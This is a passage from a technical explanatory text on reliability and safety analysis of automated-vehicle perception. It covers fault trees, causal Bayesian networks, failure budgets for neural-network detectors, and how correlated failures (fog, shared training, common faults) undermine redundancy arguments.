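For events this rare, adding the three probabilities gives almost the same answer. The vehicle fails to brake in about 2.1 of every million encounters. The computer fails a thousand times less often than the camera network misses someone, and it ranked far below the camera network in the FMEA table. But because the computer has no backup, it contributes as much to the total as the two detectors together.

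A cut set is a set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if no smaller set within it is also enough. The tree has 13 cut sets, such as "camera and computer", but only three are minimal: the computer alone, the brakes alone, and the two detectors together. The minimal cut sets with one member are the single points of failure. Software lists the minimal cut sets when a tree is too large to check by eye.

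Analysts also rank the basic events by importance. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) describes two common measures. For independent events, Birnbaum importance is the probability of the top event if a part has certainly failed, minus its probability if the part certainly works. It is almost 1 for the computer and the brakes and about 0.001 for each detector. Risk reduction worth is the present total divided by what would remain if the part never failed. It is 2.1/1.1 ≈ 1.9 for the camera network, the radar detector and the computer, and 2.1/2.0 = 1.05 for the brakes. Brake failure would almost certainly cause the top event, but better brakes would prevent hardly any of these failures.

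A fault tree of this kind contains only yes-or-no events, so a failure either passes through a gate or does not. A detection that arrives 0.2 s late is harmless for a pedestrian 60 m away but dangerous for one at 31 m, so the analyst has to choose a threshold and count everything beyond it as a failure. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, add that the focus on failures makes it hard to include human factors or functional insufficiency. Dynamic fault trees extend the method with gates for the order and timing of events.

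### Error models attached to the architecture

An analyst who draws a fault tree by hand has to know every path that a failure can take, and has to redraw the tree when the design changes. Architecture error models reduce this work. Engineers first describe the system's programs, the computers they run on and the connections between them in a formal language such as AADL (the Architecture Analysis and Design Language). An AADL extension, the Error Model Annex, lets them attach a small failure model to each component.

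Rugina, Kanoun and Kaâniche (2007), in *An Architecture-Based Dependability Modeling Framework Using AADL*, explain the method with a component that has two states, error-free and failed. Four rules describe its behaviour:

- An internal fault takes it from error-free to failed, at an average rate λ.
- A propagation that arrives from another component also takes it to failed.
- A restart takes it back to error-free, at an average rate μ.
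- When it has failed, it sends a propagation to the components connected to it, with probability *p*.

Suppose the camera network's program crashes once in 1,000 hours on average and takes 0.01 hours (36 s) to restart. Its crash rate is then λ = 0.001 per hour and its restart rate is μ = 100 per hour, so it is down for a fraction λ/(λ + μ) ≈ 0.00001 of the time. If a crash makes fusion fail with probability 0.2, and a fusion failure stops the planner with probability 0.5, then camera crashes stop the planner 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0001 times per hour, or once in 10,000 hours. If the planner's own bugs stop it once in 20,000 hours, camera crashes stop it twice as often.

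These paths follow from the design, so engineers don't have to draw them. *Software Dependability Modeling Using An Industry-Standard Architecture Description Language* (Rugina, Feiler and colleagues, 2008) describes how an outgoing propagation follows a connection and takes effect if the receiving component declares an incoming propagation of the same name. Propagations also follow the link between a program and the computer it runs on, so in the delivery vehicle, a failure of the shared computer reaches all five programs without a separate entry for each. Conditions called guards can mask a propagation. For example, if fusion fails only when both detectors have failed, a guard acts as an AND gate. To obtain probabilities for the whole system, engineers convert the combined model into a standard mathematical form, such as a Markov chain, which describes random jumps between states.

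The method can include repair, which the simple fault tree above leaves out. In Rugina and colleagues' main example, three programs form a chain, each using the result of the one before, and the third can restart only when the first two are working. The design had no data connection to convey this rule, so the researchers had to add a recovery program to the architecture to provide a path for the propagations. They recommend building such models in rounds, first with each component in isolation, then with propagation and finally with recovery, and checking the model after each round.

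The tool will likewise miss the camera's tilt under braking unless an engineer adds that dependence. Such an omission is easy to overlook, because the tool treats a component with no declared incoming propagation as immune to its neighbours' failures.

Undetected failures cause a further problem. Rugina and colleagues model a pair of identical programs in which the standby takes over when a propagation signals that the active one has failed. A camera network that misses a pedestrian sends no such signal, so a model that includes only visible failures would overestimate how much the backup helps. Engineers can add a state for "running but wrong", but the number of combinations grows quickly. Six parts with two states each have 2⁶ = 64 combinations. With four states each (correct, silent, late and wrong), they have 4⁶ = 4,096.

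Each connection also needs a value of *p*, which no handbook lists for learned components. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) describes a way to estimate it from data. Working only in a simulator, the researchers injected errors into an autonomous vehicle's AI modules, recorded the errors that followed, and fitted a statistical model of the hidden propagation between modules. This model predicted errors more accurately than reliability models that ignored propagation.

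### Shared causes, and the difference between seeing and forcing

The fault tree gave a double miss a probability of 1 in a million because it treated the two misses as independent. Now suppose there is fog in 1% of encounters. Each detector misses a pedestrian with probability 0.05 in fog and 0.0005 otherwise, and within each kind of weather the two are independent. The average miss rate of either detector is

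0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0005 = 0.000995,

or almost exactly the 0.001 in the tree. Engineers who test each detector separately would notice nothing wrong with the tree's numbers. But both detectors miss the same pedestrian with probability

0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² ≈ 0.0000252,

which is 25 times as high as the tree's figure. With the computer and the brakes included, the vehicle fails to brake in about 26 of every million encounters instead of 2.1.

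A Bayesian network can represent this. Arrows connect its variables, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Here fog points to "camera misses" and to "radar misses". The network is causal if every arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Unlike the basic events of an ordinary fault tree, the variables need not be independent and can have more than two values, such as sun, rain and snow.

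A causal network also gives different answers to two questions that sound alike. One is how often the radar detector misses a pedestrian in those encounters where the camera network has missed them. The observed miss is evidence of fog:

P(fog | camera misses) = 0.0005/0.000995 ≈ 0.50.

Half of the camera network's misses happen in fog, although fog is present in only 1% of encounters. In these cases the radar detector misses with probability 0.05, and in the others with 0.0005, so on average

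P(radar misses | camera misses) ≈ 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.025.

The other question is how often the radar detector misses if an engineer makes the camera network miss, for example by deleting the pedestrian from its output. This says nothing about the weather, so fog keeps its usual probability of 1%:

P(radar misses | do(camera misses)) = 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.001.

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025), the do-operator replaces the equation that determines a variable with a fixed value. In the diagram, this removes every arrow into the variable but keeps the arrows out of it, so the effects of the forced value still spread through the model.

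If engineers test the backup by deleting camera detections on randomly chosen drives, the radar detector finds 999 of 1,000 pedestrians. When the camera network itself misses pedestrians, the radar detector finds only about 975 of 1,000. Both numbers are correct, but confusing them is dangerous. To measure the real protection, the engineers would have to delete detections mostly in fog or use records of natural misses.

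Forcing a value in the model also helps investigate an accident. Suppose the records show that both detectors missed the pedestrian and that the computer had crashed. A working computer alone would not have prevented the collision, because neither detector had found the pedestrian, and a working camera network alone would not have prevented it, because the computer was down. Simply testing whether the accident would have happened without a given failure therefore identifies none of the three failures as a cause.

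Caltais and colleagues avoid this result by using Pearl and Joseph Halpern's definition of causation, which lets the analyst change other parts of the situation while testing one of them. Under two of the definition's three versions, every basic event in a minimal cut set that occurred is a cause, so all three failures count as causes. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses interventions in the same framework to explain the failures of an autonomous car.

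### A causal network for a perception system

Gansch and colleagues, from Bosch and two German research institutes, compared causal networks with fault trees for automated driving. They chose probabilities to resemble those of a real system but did not measure them on one.

Their first example is a camera-based detector that misses 5.5% of objects. The weather affects how brightly lit the objects are, and both weather and brightness affect the detector. The probabilities in the study give these miss rates:

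| Brightness | Miss rate in scenes observed at this brightness | Miss rate if every scene had this brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

In the observed scenes, the detector performs best when brightness is high. But most bright scenes are sunny, and the detector does better in sunshine at any brightness. With the mix of weather held constant, high brightness is the worst of the three brightness levels. An engineer who trusted the correlation would brighten the images before detection, which by calculation would slightly raise the overall miss rate, from 5.5% to 5.66%. Moving them towards medium brightness instead, based on the causal analysis, would slightly lower it, to 5.39%.

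The larger example has two sensors, each with its own detection software, and a fusion step that rarely misses an object unless both sensors do. The first sensor has trouble with small or hidden objects, and the second with dense traffic and distant objects. The fault tree treats these four conditions as independent. In the causal network, dense traffic also hides objects from the first sensor, so it affects both sensors.

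The two models give different estimates of how much the miss rate would fall if no objects were hidden. Making every object fully visible without changing the traffic would cut the miss rate by a factor of 1.97. The system's average miss rate is 2.49 times the rate in scenes where nothing is hidden, which suggests a larger reduction, but part of that difference exists because those scenes also have lighter traffic.

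The network can also separate the routes by which a condition does harm. Dense traffic makes a miss 9.6 times as likely as light traffic does. The effect through the second sensor alone is a factor of 8.1, compared with 1.2 through hidden objects and the first sensor. A developer with time for one improvement should therefore improve the second sensor's performance in dense traffic. Forcing two conditions at once serves a similar purpose to cut sets. The worst pair, dense traffic with largely hidden objects, makes a miss 32 times as likely as light traffic with nothing hidden.

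The study shows that a wrong causal model can lead to a harmful design change, but it cannot show how often this happens in practice, because its numbers are illustrative. The results also depend on the arrows in the model. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw these and to take the probabilities from data, since people estimate probabilities badly. If the experts leave out fog, the calculation will again treat two detectors in fog as independent.

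### From a failure budget to a learned detector

Engineers can also use a fault tree in reverse. They set an acceptable probability for the top event, divide it among the branches and derive a maximum failure probability for each component. Suppose the delivery vehicle may fail to brake in 3 of every million encounters. The computer and the brakes account for 1.1 of these failures, which leaves 1.9 for cases where both detectors miss. If misses were independent, each detector could miss with a probability of up to √0.0000019 ≈ 0.0014, and both already miss less often than that.

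In the fog example, however, double misses occur 25 times in a million encounters, far above the budget. Almost all of them happen in fog. To meet the budget with clear-weather performance unchanged, each detector would have to miss no more than about 1.3% of pedestrians in fog instead of 5%. Developers could not work out this fog requirement from a target for the average miss rate.

Aviation engineers normally assign failure probabilities only to hardware, and require a strict development process for software. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, by Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center, instead sets a limit on how often a neural network may fail. The network detects "No Entry" signs in camera images for a braking system used while an aircraft is on the ground. The system alerts the crew if the aircraft approaches a prohibited area. The fault tree allows the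 network to miss a sign in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

The network sees the sign in 12 successive images, and the software confirms it if the network finds it in at least 6. The system therefore fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If each image is an independent trial with miss probability *p*, the probability of failure is

P(at least 7 misses) = Σ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* = 7 to 12,

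where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The budget of 0.0002 permits a *p* of up to about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 0.00005. A network that misses one image in ten could thus meet a budget of 2 in 10,000.

The number of test images follows from the margin between 0.124 and 0.1. Pai asks that the measured miss rate lie within half of this margin, 0.012, of the true one, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. A standard inequality then requires

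*n* ≥ ln(2/0.001)/(2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

independent images that are representative of actual use.

The assumption that misses are independent across the 12 images is weak, because a network that misses a sign in one image will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, the network would miss a given sign in all 12 images or in none. A network with a miss rate of 0.1 per image would then overlook one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget, and still pass the test on separate images.

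Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that developers must verify them with realistic image sequences. The requirement for the whole sequence is therefore decisive, and verifying it takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that the network overlooks fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, testers would need about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure. The analysis also leaves out false alarms. A lower confirmation threshold would reduce overlooked signs but probably produce more unnecessary alerts.

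### Whether a neural network has a failure rate

All of these calculations need a failure probability for each component. One can object that a neural network has no such probability, because a trained network is deterministic and so seems to get a fixed set of images wrong rather than fail at some rate.

Pai replies that the randomness lies in the input. If Pr(*x*) is the probability of meeting image *x* in use, the network's failure probability is the sum of Pr(*x*) over all images it gets wrong. This is a legitimate probability, but it depends on where the network operates, as the comparison of dry days and rainy nights showed. That dependence is not visible from a single number in a fault tree.

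Analysts can use a separate number for each situation. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) did this in *MTBF Model for AVs* for cars that follow other cars on a motorway. They multiplied the rate of serious perception misses by the chance that a car is in a situation where a miss leads to a collision, and they estimated that chance from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. The share of time in which a car would collide if it overlooked the vehicle ahead was 31% at 80–100 km/h, 18% at 100–130 km/h and 12% at higher speeds. The average, weighted by the time cars spend at each speed, is about 20%, so about one serious miss in five leads to a collision.

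The multiplication leaves out every cause of collisions other than perception. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, derive the same kind of product from Bayes' rule and state that it holds only if faulty perception is the sole possible cause of failure. Oboril and colleagues also treat misses and dangerous situations as independent, which is doubtful because dense traffic could increase both, as it does in the causal network above.

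The method needs a great deal of data. Human drivers on German motorways have a serious accident about once in 130,000 hours. To reach even 100,000 hours between such accidents, a perception system can have at most one serious miss in 20,000 hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 hours of representative driving without a serious miss. Oboril and colleagues tried out their method on a 1.4-hour recording that contained three such misses, spread over 17 images. They treated each image as a new event and calculated one collision every 0.4 hours. The detector was a research model that used a single type of sensor, so the result is weak evidence about commercial vehicles. Even the 150 hours of traffic recordings were too short, because the distribution of speeds was still changing as the researchers added more files.

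In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) divided driving into eight states, based on whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is moving fast or slowly, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. They gave the perception system the same probability of overlooking a hazard, first in one state and then in another. These failures mattered most for serious accidents when the car was driving fast between intersections, and more for minor accidents when it was driving slowly at intersections. A developer could use these results to decide where better perception would prevent the most harm.

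Most of the rates at which cars move between the eight states came from recordings of human drivers. One kind of transition occurred 2,870 times in the data and another only twice, so the estimate for the second could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Some values, such as the rate at which detected hazards still lead to accidents, may be impossible to measure accurately. Popov and colleagues tried a range of values for these and checked how much the result changed.

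Evidence theory can represent ignorance numerically. It lets an analyst assign some probability to a group of outcomes instead of dividing all of it among individual outcomes, as ordinary probability requires. In an example by Gansch and Adee, a camera system shown a pedestrian reports a pedestrian with probability 0.9, a car with 0.005 and nothing with 0.045. The remaining 0.05 is assigned to "car or pedestrian" because the developers do not yet know the system's performance well enough to divide it. The probability of correct detection is therefore between 0.90 and 0.95. The example also assumes that 10% of the objects on the road are of a kind that the developers did not foresee. More testing narrows the range for correct detection, but reducing the share of unforeseen objects requires a better study of what is on the road.

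Ranges like these can become very wide in the result for the whole system. If engineers know only that each detector in the delivery vehicle misses between 3% and 10% of pedestrians in fog, the vehicle could fail to brake in anywhere from 10 to 101 of every million encounters. This range reflects the engineers' uncertainty better than a single figure of 26, but it may be too wide to decide whether the vehicle is safe. Rueß and Burton warn that evidence theory and Bayesian networks can give implausible results when used to calculate confidence in a safety argument. Their warning applies to inputs that are judgements about how far to trust the evidence, not to measured detection rates.

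Each of these replies to the objection replaces one number with many, all of which must be estimated from data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that estimating even a single failure rate takes a great deal of data when the component is reliable, so analysts should state how uncertain the estimate is. In a Bayesian network, the size of a variable's probability table grows exponentially with the number of causes. A detector affected by six conditions with three values each needs 3⁶ = 729 miss rates. If a typical rate is 1 in 1,000 and the engineers want to see about ten misses for each combination, they need about 7.3 million encounters, and many more if some combinations are rare. Oboril and colleagues advise using fewer and broader categories when data are scarce. This makes the estimates steadier, but a category that combines fog with clear weather will again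 hide most of the double misses.

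## Failures that happen together and the limits of redundancy

The fault tree for the delivery vehicle underestimated double misses about 25-fold because it left out fog, a common cause of misses by both detectors. Common causes do the most damage where engineers rely on redundancy, giving several components the same job so that one can fail without harm. For example, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues note in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) that backup systems in the North American blackout of 2003 failed in the same way as the primary systems because the two were not diverse.

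### The argument for redundancy

Nobody can drive long enough to show directly that an automated vehicle is far safer than a human driver. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, proposes a way round this. Weast worked for Intel and its driving-technology company Mobileye. The proposed vehicle has two channels, each a complete perception system that could guide the vehicle alone. One uses only cameras, the other radar and LiDAR. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

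1. Each channel makes a dangerous mistake at most once in 10,000 hours, which testing can show.
2. The channels fail independently.
3. The vehicle is in danger only when both fail at the same time.
4. The rates therefore multiply, and the vehicle is in danger once in 100 million hours.

To support the claim about one channel with 95% confidence, testers need about 30,000 hours without a dangerous mistake, which a fleet of 100 cars can drive in a few months. Testing the conclusion directly would take about 300 million hours, or 10,000 times as long.

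The multiplication has a problem with units. Each rate is a number of failures per hour, so their product is a number per hour squared, which is not a rate. The calculation needs a window of time, *T*, within which two failures count as simultaneous. If each channel fails λ times per hour, it fails in a given window with probability λ*T*, and both fail in the same window with probability λ²*T*². There are 1/*T* windows in an hour, so double failures occur λ²*T* times per hour. For λ = 1/10,000, this gives:

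| Window | When it applies | Average time between double failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Each channel recovers almost at once | 360 billion hours |
| 1 hour | A failure lasts about as long as a trip | 100 million hours |
| 300 hours | A failure stays unnoticed until the next service | 330,000 hours |

Weast's figure is correct for a one-hour window. The danger shown in the bottom row is realistic, because redundancy can hide a failure. Possenti and colleagues point out that many fusion methods compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying which one is faulty. A vehicle with a failed radar may drive normally on its camera for weeks, with no redundancy left.

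The paper contains two other errors. It converts 10 million hours at 30 miles per hour into 30 billion miles instead of 300 million. It also calls the two-channel vehicle 10,000 times safer than a human driver, although its own figure of one human crash in 50,000 hours gives a factor of 2,000. Neither weakens the argument, which depends almost entirely on whether the channels fail independently.

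### Joint failures and correlation

A small departure from independence is enough to cancel most of the benefit. Let *F*₁ be 1 when the first channel fails and 0 when it works, define *F*₂ in the same way for the other channel, and let each fail with probability *p*. The average of the product *F*₁*F*₂ is then the probability that both fail. The covariance of *F*₁ and *F*₂ is the amount by which this exceeds *p*². Dividing the covariance by *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of each variable, gives the correlation ρ, so

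P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

At ρ = 0 the failures are independent, and at ρ = 1 the channels always fail together. With *p* = 0.0001 per hour, as in Weast's example, the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | Probability that both fail in the same hour | Average time between double failures | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000001 | 100 million hours | 10,000 times |
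| 0.01 | about 0.000001 | 990,000 hours | 99 times |
| 0.6 | about 0.00006 | 17,000 hours | 1.7 times |

A correlation of 0.01 makes double failures a hundred times as frequent as they would be if the two channels failed independently, because ρ*p* is much larger than *p*² when *p* is small, though most fields would treat a correlation that low as zero. Weast's target for the whole system is 10 million hours between failures, and the two channels would meet it only if ρ were below about 0.0009.

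In the fog example, each detector misses a pedestrian with probability 0.000995, and both miss with probability 0.0000252. The correlation is therefore

ρ = (0.0000252 − 0.000995²)/(0.000995 × 0.999005) ≈ 0.024.

A correlation of only 0.024 is thus enough to raise double misses about 25-fold.

The correlation changes when the detectors improve more in some conditions than in others. Suppose developers cut the miss rate in clear weather to a tenth, from 0.0005 to 0.00005, but make no progress in fog. Each detector's average miss rate almost halves, to 0.00055, but double misses fall only from 25.2 to 25.0 per million encounters, and ρ rises to 0.045. If the developers instead cut the miss rate in fog to a tenth, the average improves by about the same amount, but double misses fall 50-fold, to 0.5 per million. A team that looks only at average miss rates cannot tell these two improvements apart.

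### Approximate independence

Weast's argument has a more careful predecessor from Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, do not require full independence. They call two failures "one side *c*-approximate independent" if

P(both fail) ≤ *c* × P(first fails) × P(second fails).

For *c* = 1, joint failures are at most as frequent as under independence. The fog example has *c* ≈ 25.

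Their design has three sub-systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous, which limits both misses and ghosts. With two detectors, a vehicle that brakes when either one reports a pedestrian has few misses but about twice as many ghosts as with a single detector. A vehicle that brakes only when both agree has few ghosts but about twice as many misses. A two-out-of-three vote misses a danger only if at least two sub-systems miss it. There are three pairs, and each pair misses together with probability at most *cp*², so the vote misses with probability at most 3*cp*². The same bound holds for ghosts, so the total error probability is at most 6*cp*².

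The target is one dangerous mistake in a billion hours. With *c* = 1, each sub-system may make a mistake about once in 77,000 hours, so tests on the order of 10⁵ hours can replace one on the order of 10⁹. With *c* = 25, each sub-system must make mistakes five times less often, about once in 390,000 hours. That is harder but still feasible, so the paper's argument holds for a moderate value of *c*, provided *c* stays constant.

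There is little reason to expect *c* to stay the same as the sub-systems improve. For two sub-systems with the same failure probability *p*, the definitions give *c* = 1 + ρ(1 − *p*)/*p*, so if the correlation ρ is constant, *c* grows as *p* falls. At one mistake in 77,000 hours, a correlation of 0.01 means that *c* is about 770. In the fog example, the improvement in clear weather raised *c* from about 25 to 83. An engineer therefore cannot use a value of *c* measured on an early version for a later, better one.

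Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the independence assumption by pointing to the different physics of the sensors. Radar works well in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, which hardly affect a camera. They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and LiDAR, but argue that the camera misses objects in these conditions, while the LiDAR reports objects that aren't there because particles in the air reflect its light. Misses by the two sensors would then remain nearly independent.

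The point about radar is strong, but the one about LiDAR is doubtful. Possenti and colleagues list fog, rain and snow as causes of shorter LiDAR range and fewer measured points, and a shorter range means that the LiDAR misses distant objects. Camera and LiDAR would then outvote a radar that had detected the pedestrian. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also expect the vehicle to drive slowly in fog, because an affected LiDAR would signal that high speed is dangerous. Driving slowly would make a mistaken emergency stop fairly harmless. It would also help with missed pedestrians, but only if the affected sensor reports the problem, and many degraded sensors do not.

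*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* introduces the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road with an example of a majority vote among three sensors. A camera, a LiDAR and a radar miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. After allowing for the small sample, the calculation assigns them miss probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the vote fails with probability 0.000011. To support the same estimate by testing only the complete system, engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a miss, a hundred times as many as in the example. If every pair of sensors had the correlation of the fog example, the vote could fail up to 13 times as often. The framework presents independence as an assumption for a first analysis and adds a separate step to look for dependence.

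### Neural networks that make the same mistakes

Sensors can work on different physical principles, but the neural networks that interpret their data may still share weaknesses. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured this on small image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters or to classify tiny colour pictures of animals and machines, then counted how often both networks misclassified the same image.

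When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was about 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for pictures. Using different architectures or different methods of setting the initial weights barely changed these figures. Training on separate images lowered the correlations, but even when the networks differed in data, architecture and initial weights, they were still about 0.58 and 0.65. Each of these networks misread about 10% of the letters. If their errors had been independent, both would have misread the same letter about 1% of the time, but a correlation of 0.58 implies about 6.5%.

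The researchers also tried to reduce the correlation during training by penalising each network for giving the other's wrong answer. A very strong penalty brought the correlation on letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. The pair did best with a mild penalty, which left the correlation near 0.5 and raised their combined accuracy from 93.5% by almost one percentage point. Low correlation is therefore a poor goal by itself, because networks can achieve it by making additional errors that they don't share.

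Giving the networks different inputs reduced the correlation much more. In another experiment, five networks each received a view of the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, a crude imitation of different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.25 without any special training. This result is encouraging for vehicles with several kinds of sensor, though the correlation is still ten times that in the fog example.

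These are historical results from toy problems, and Gottschalk and colleagues say that the results do not apply directly to cameras, LiDAR and radar. The networks also made errors on 10 to 34% of the images, while a useful pedestrian detector makes far fewer. Better training could remove the shared errors, or it could remove the easy ones and leave cases that are difficult for every network, so it is hard to predict how the correlation changes as errors become rare. To settle the question for vehicles, researchers would have to run camera, LiDAR and radar detectors on the same real encounters and count the joint misses. Public driving data would cover only part of the problem because, according to Possenti and colleagues, datasets of adverse conditions concentrate on weather and contain few hardware, calibration or combined faults.

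Gottschalk and colleagues also showed that proving a low correlation between channels takes about as much testing as redundancy was supposed to avoid. If two channels each fail with probability *p*, they provide the benefit of independence only when their correlation ρ is no larger than about *p*. With *N* joint observations, the uncertainty in a measured correlation near zero is about 1/√*N*, so showing that ρ is below *p* takes a few times 1/*p*² observations. A direct test of the whole system takes about as long, because independent channels fail together once every 1/*p*² observations on average, and the test must last a few times that interval. For Weast's channels, either method requires hundreds of millions of hours.

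Only scenes that both channels have processed can reveal joint failures, so testing the channels on separate data does not help. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that a direct test of perception against a standard well above human safety would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent networks would reduce this to about 52 million, but two networks with a correlation of 0.01 would still need about 37 billion. Redundancy would still reduce the amount of testing, but a test of that size is hardly feasible.

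### Programs written independently

Software engineers met the same problem long before neural networks became common. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the computer runs every version and takes a majority vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986. Without communicating with one another, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile (recounted in Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). On a million random inputs, several versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

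The theorists Eckhardt and Lee showed why separate work does not guarantee independent failures. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. Even if the authors of two versions never influence each other, the probability that both versions fail is the average of θ(*x*)² over all inputs:

P(both fail) = *p*² + Var(θ).

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard. The fog calculation is a special case with one hard kind of input and one easy kind.

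If different inputs are difficult for the two methods, the variance becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose that fog impairs only the camera network, and that metal barriers, present in another 1% of encounters, impair only the radar detector. Each detector still has an average miss rate of 0.000995, but both now miss together in only about 0.75 of every million encounters, fewer than the 0.99 expected if their misses were independent. So redundant detectors can in principle fail together less often than independent ones would. Engineers get this benefit by choosing methods with different weaknesses, but using separate teams does not by itself ensure that the weaknesses differ.

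Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and asked for one program from each of 69 combinations. Of these, 48 passed the original admission test of 200 inputs. They ran all 48 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the language did not remove the overlap, since the programs in each of the three languages had 419 joint failures among themselves.

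Most of the shared failures came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions, including some by different agents, calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one may contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 is enough. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to compare angles.

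Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. No failures occurred in 68% of the groups, compared with 56% of the single programs.

The average for single programs makes voting look somewhat more effective than it is, because one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all single-program failures, and two correct programs can always outvote it. Without that program, the average would be about 173. Voting removed errors unique to one program, and errors shared by many programs can explain the failures that remained. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each. If all 18 share the same 419 failing inputs, then 5,406 of the groups contain at least two of them, and the average over all groups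 is 5,406 × 419/17,296 ≈ 131, which matches the observed average.

The experiment used a single specification, so its numbers do not carry over to other software, but the pattern agrees with older evidence. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, experiments with conventional software show that adding a second, diverse version typically reduces the probability of failure by a factor of 10 to 100. That is a large reduction, but much smaller than would be expected if reliable components failed independently. They add that it matters whether the channels give the same wrong answer. If a pedestrian is 30 m away, fusion can detect a disagreement when two detectors report 62 m and 45 m, but not when both report an empty road.

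Retraining can change which failures two channels share. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise attacks in records of computer network traffic, and then retrained it with twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test records rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 records that it had classified correctly before. In a vehicle, such new errors could involve the same objects that a LiDAR misses. The researchers did not test that case, but it follows that a correlation between two channels' failures measured before an update may be wrong afterwards, even if every average has improved.

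### Causes that reach several sensors

Some common causes of failure act before any neural network processes the data. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues reviewed faults in cameras, LiDAR and radar and sorted them by origin into five categories. Their taxonomy is a useful checklist for common causes, although a cause that can affect every type of sensor may not affect them all at once.

| Category | Example | Sensors it can affect |
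|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A laser diode loses power | LiDAR |
| Environmental | Mud covers the protective window | Camera, LiDAR and radar |
| Calibration | Vibration shifts the sensors relative to each other | Camera, LiDAR and radar |
| Software | Time stamps no longer match | Camera, LiDAR and radar |
| Synergistic (several causes interact) | Moisture enters through a cracked lens and condenses | Camera |

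Redundancy helps most against hardware faults, because a worn laser diode in the LiDAR does not affect the camera. It helps least against environmental causes, because mud or fog can affect several sensors at once. Calibration and software faults often make comparisons between sensors unreliable, as the drifting clocks and the turned radar did in the delivery vehicle. Software faults here include only those in the programs inside the sensors, not those in the neural networks that later process the sensors' output.

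The synergistic category contradicts another assumption of simple fault trees, that causes act separately. A small crack in a lens may do little harm on a dry day, and condensation on an intact lens may clear quickly. When both occur, moisture enters the lens through the crack and scatters light in complicated ways. Similarly, a small error in camera-LiDAR alignment may be tolerable until fog leaves few points for matching their data. A vehicle could therefore pass tests of each fault alone and still fail when the two coincide.

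Fusion cannot correct for a fault that affects all of its inputs. It may even make matters worse, because fusion software usually treats agreement between sensors as evidence that their readings are correct. When mud covers both the camera and the radar of the delivery vehicle, both detectors report an empty road. Extra sensors behind the same panel would increase the agreement without adding information.

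A common cause can also connect parts that are not backups for each other. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and also makes the road slippery. Suppose the delivery vehicle normally detects pedestrians at 60 m, but only at 35 m in rain, and that a wet road reduces its deceleration from 5 to 3.5 m/s². It needs 30 m to stop on a dry road and 7.5 + 225/7 ≈ 40 m on a wet one. It could therefore stop in time with either late detection or a slippery road alone, but not with both. If it rains 10% of the time, both occur together 10% of the time, but a model that treats them as independent would give a figure of only 1%.

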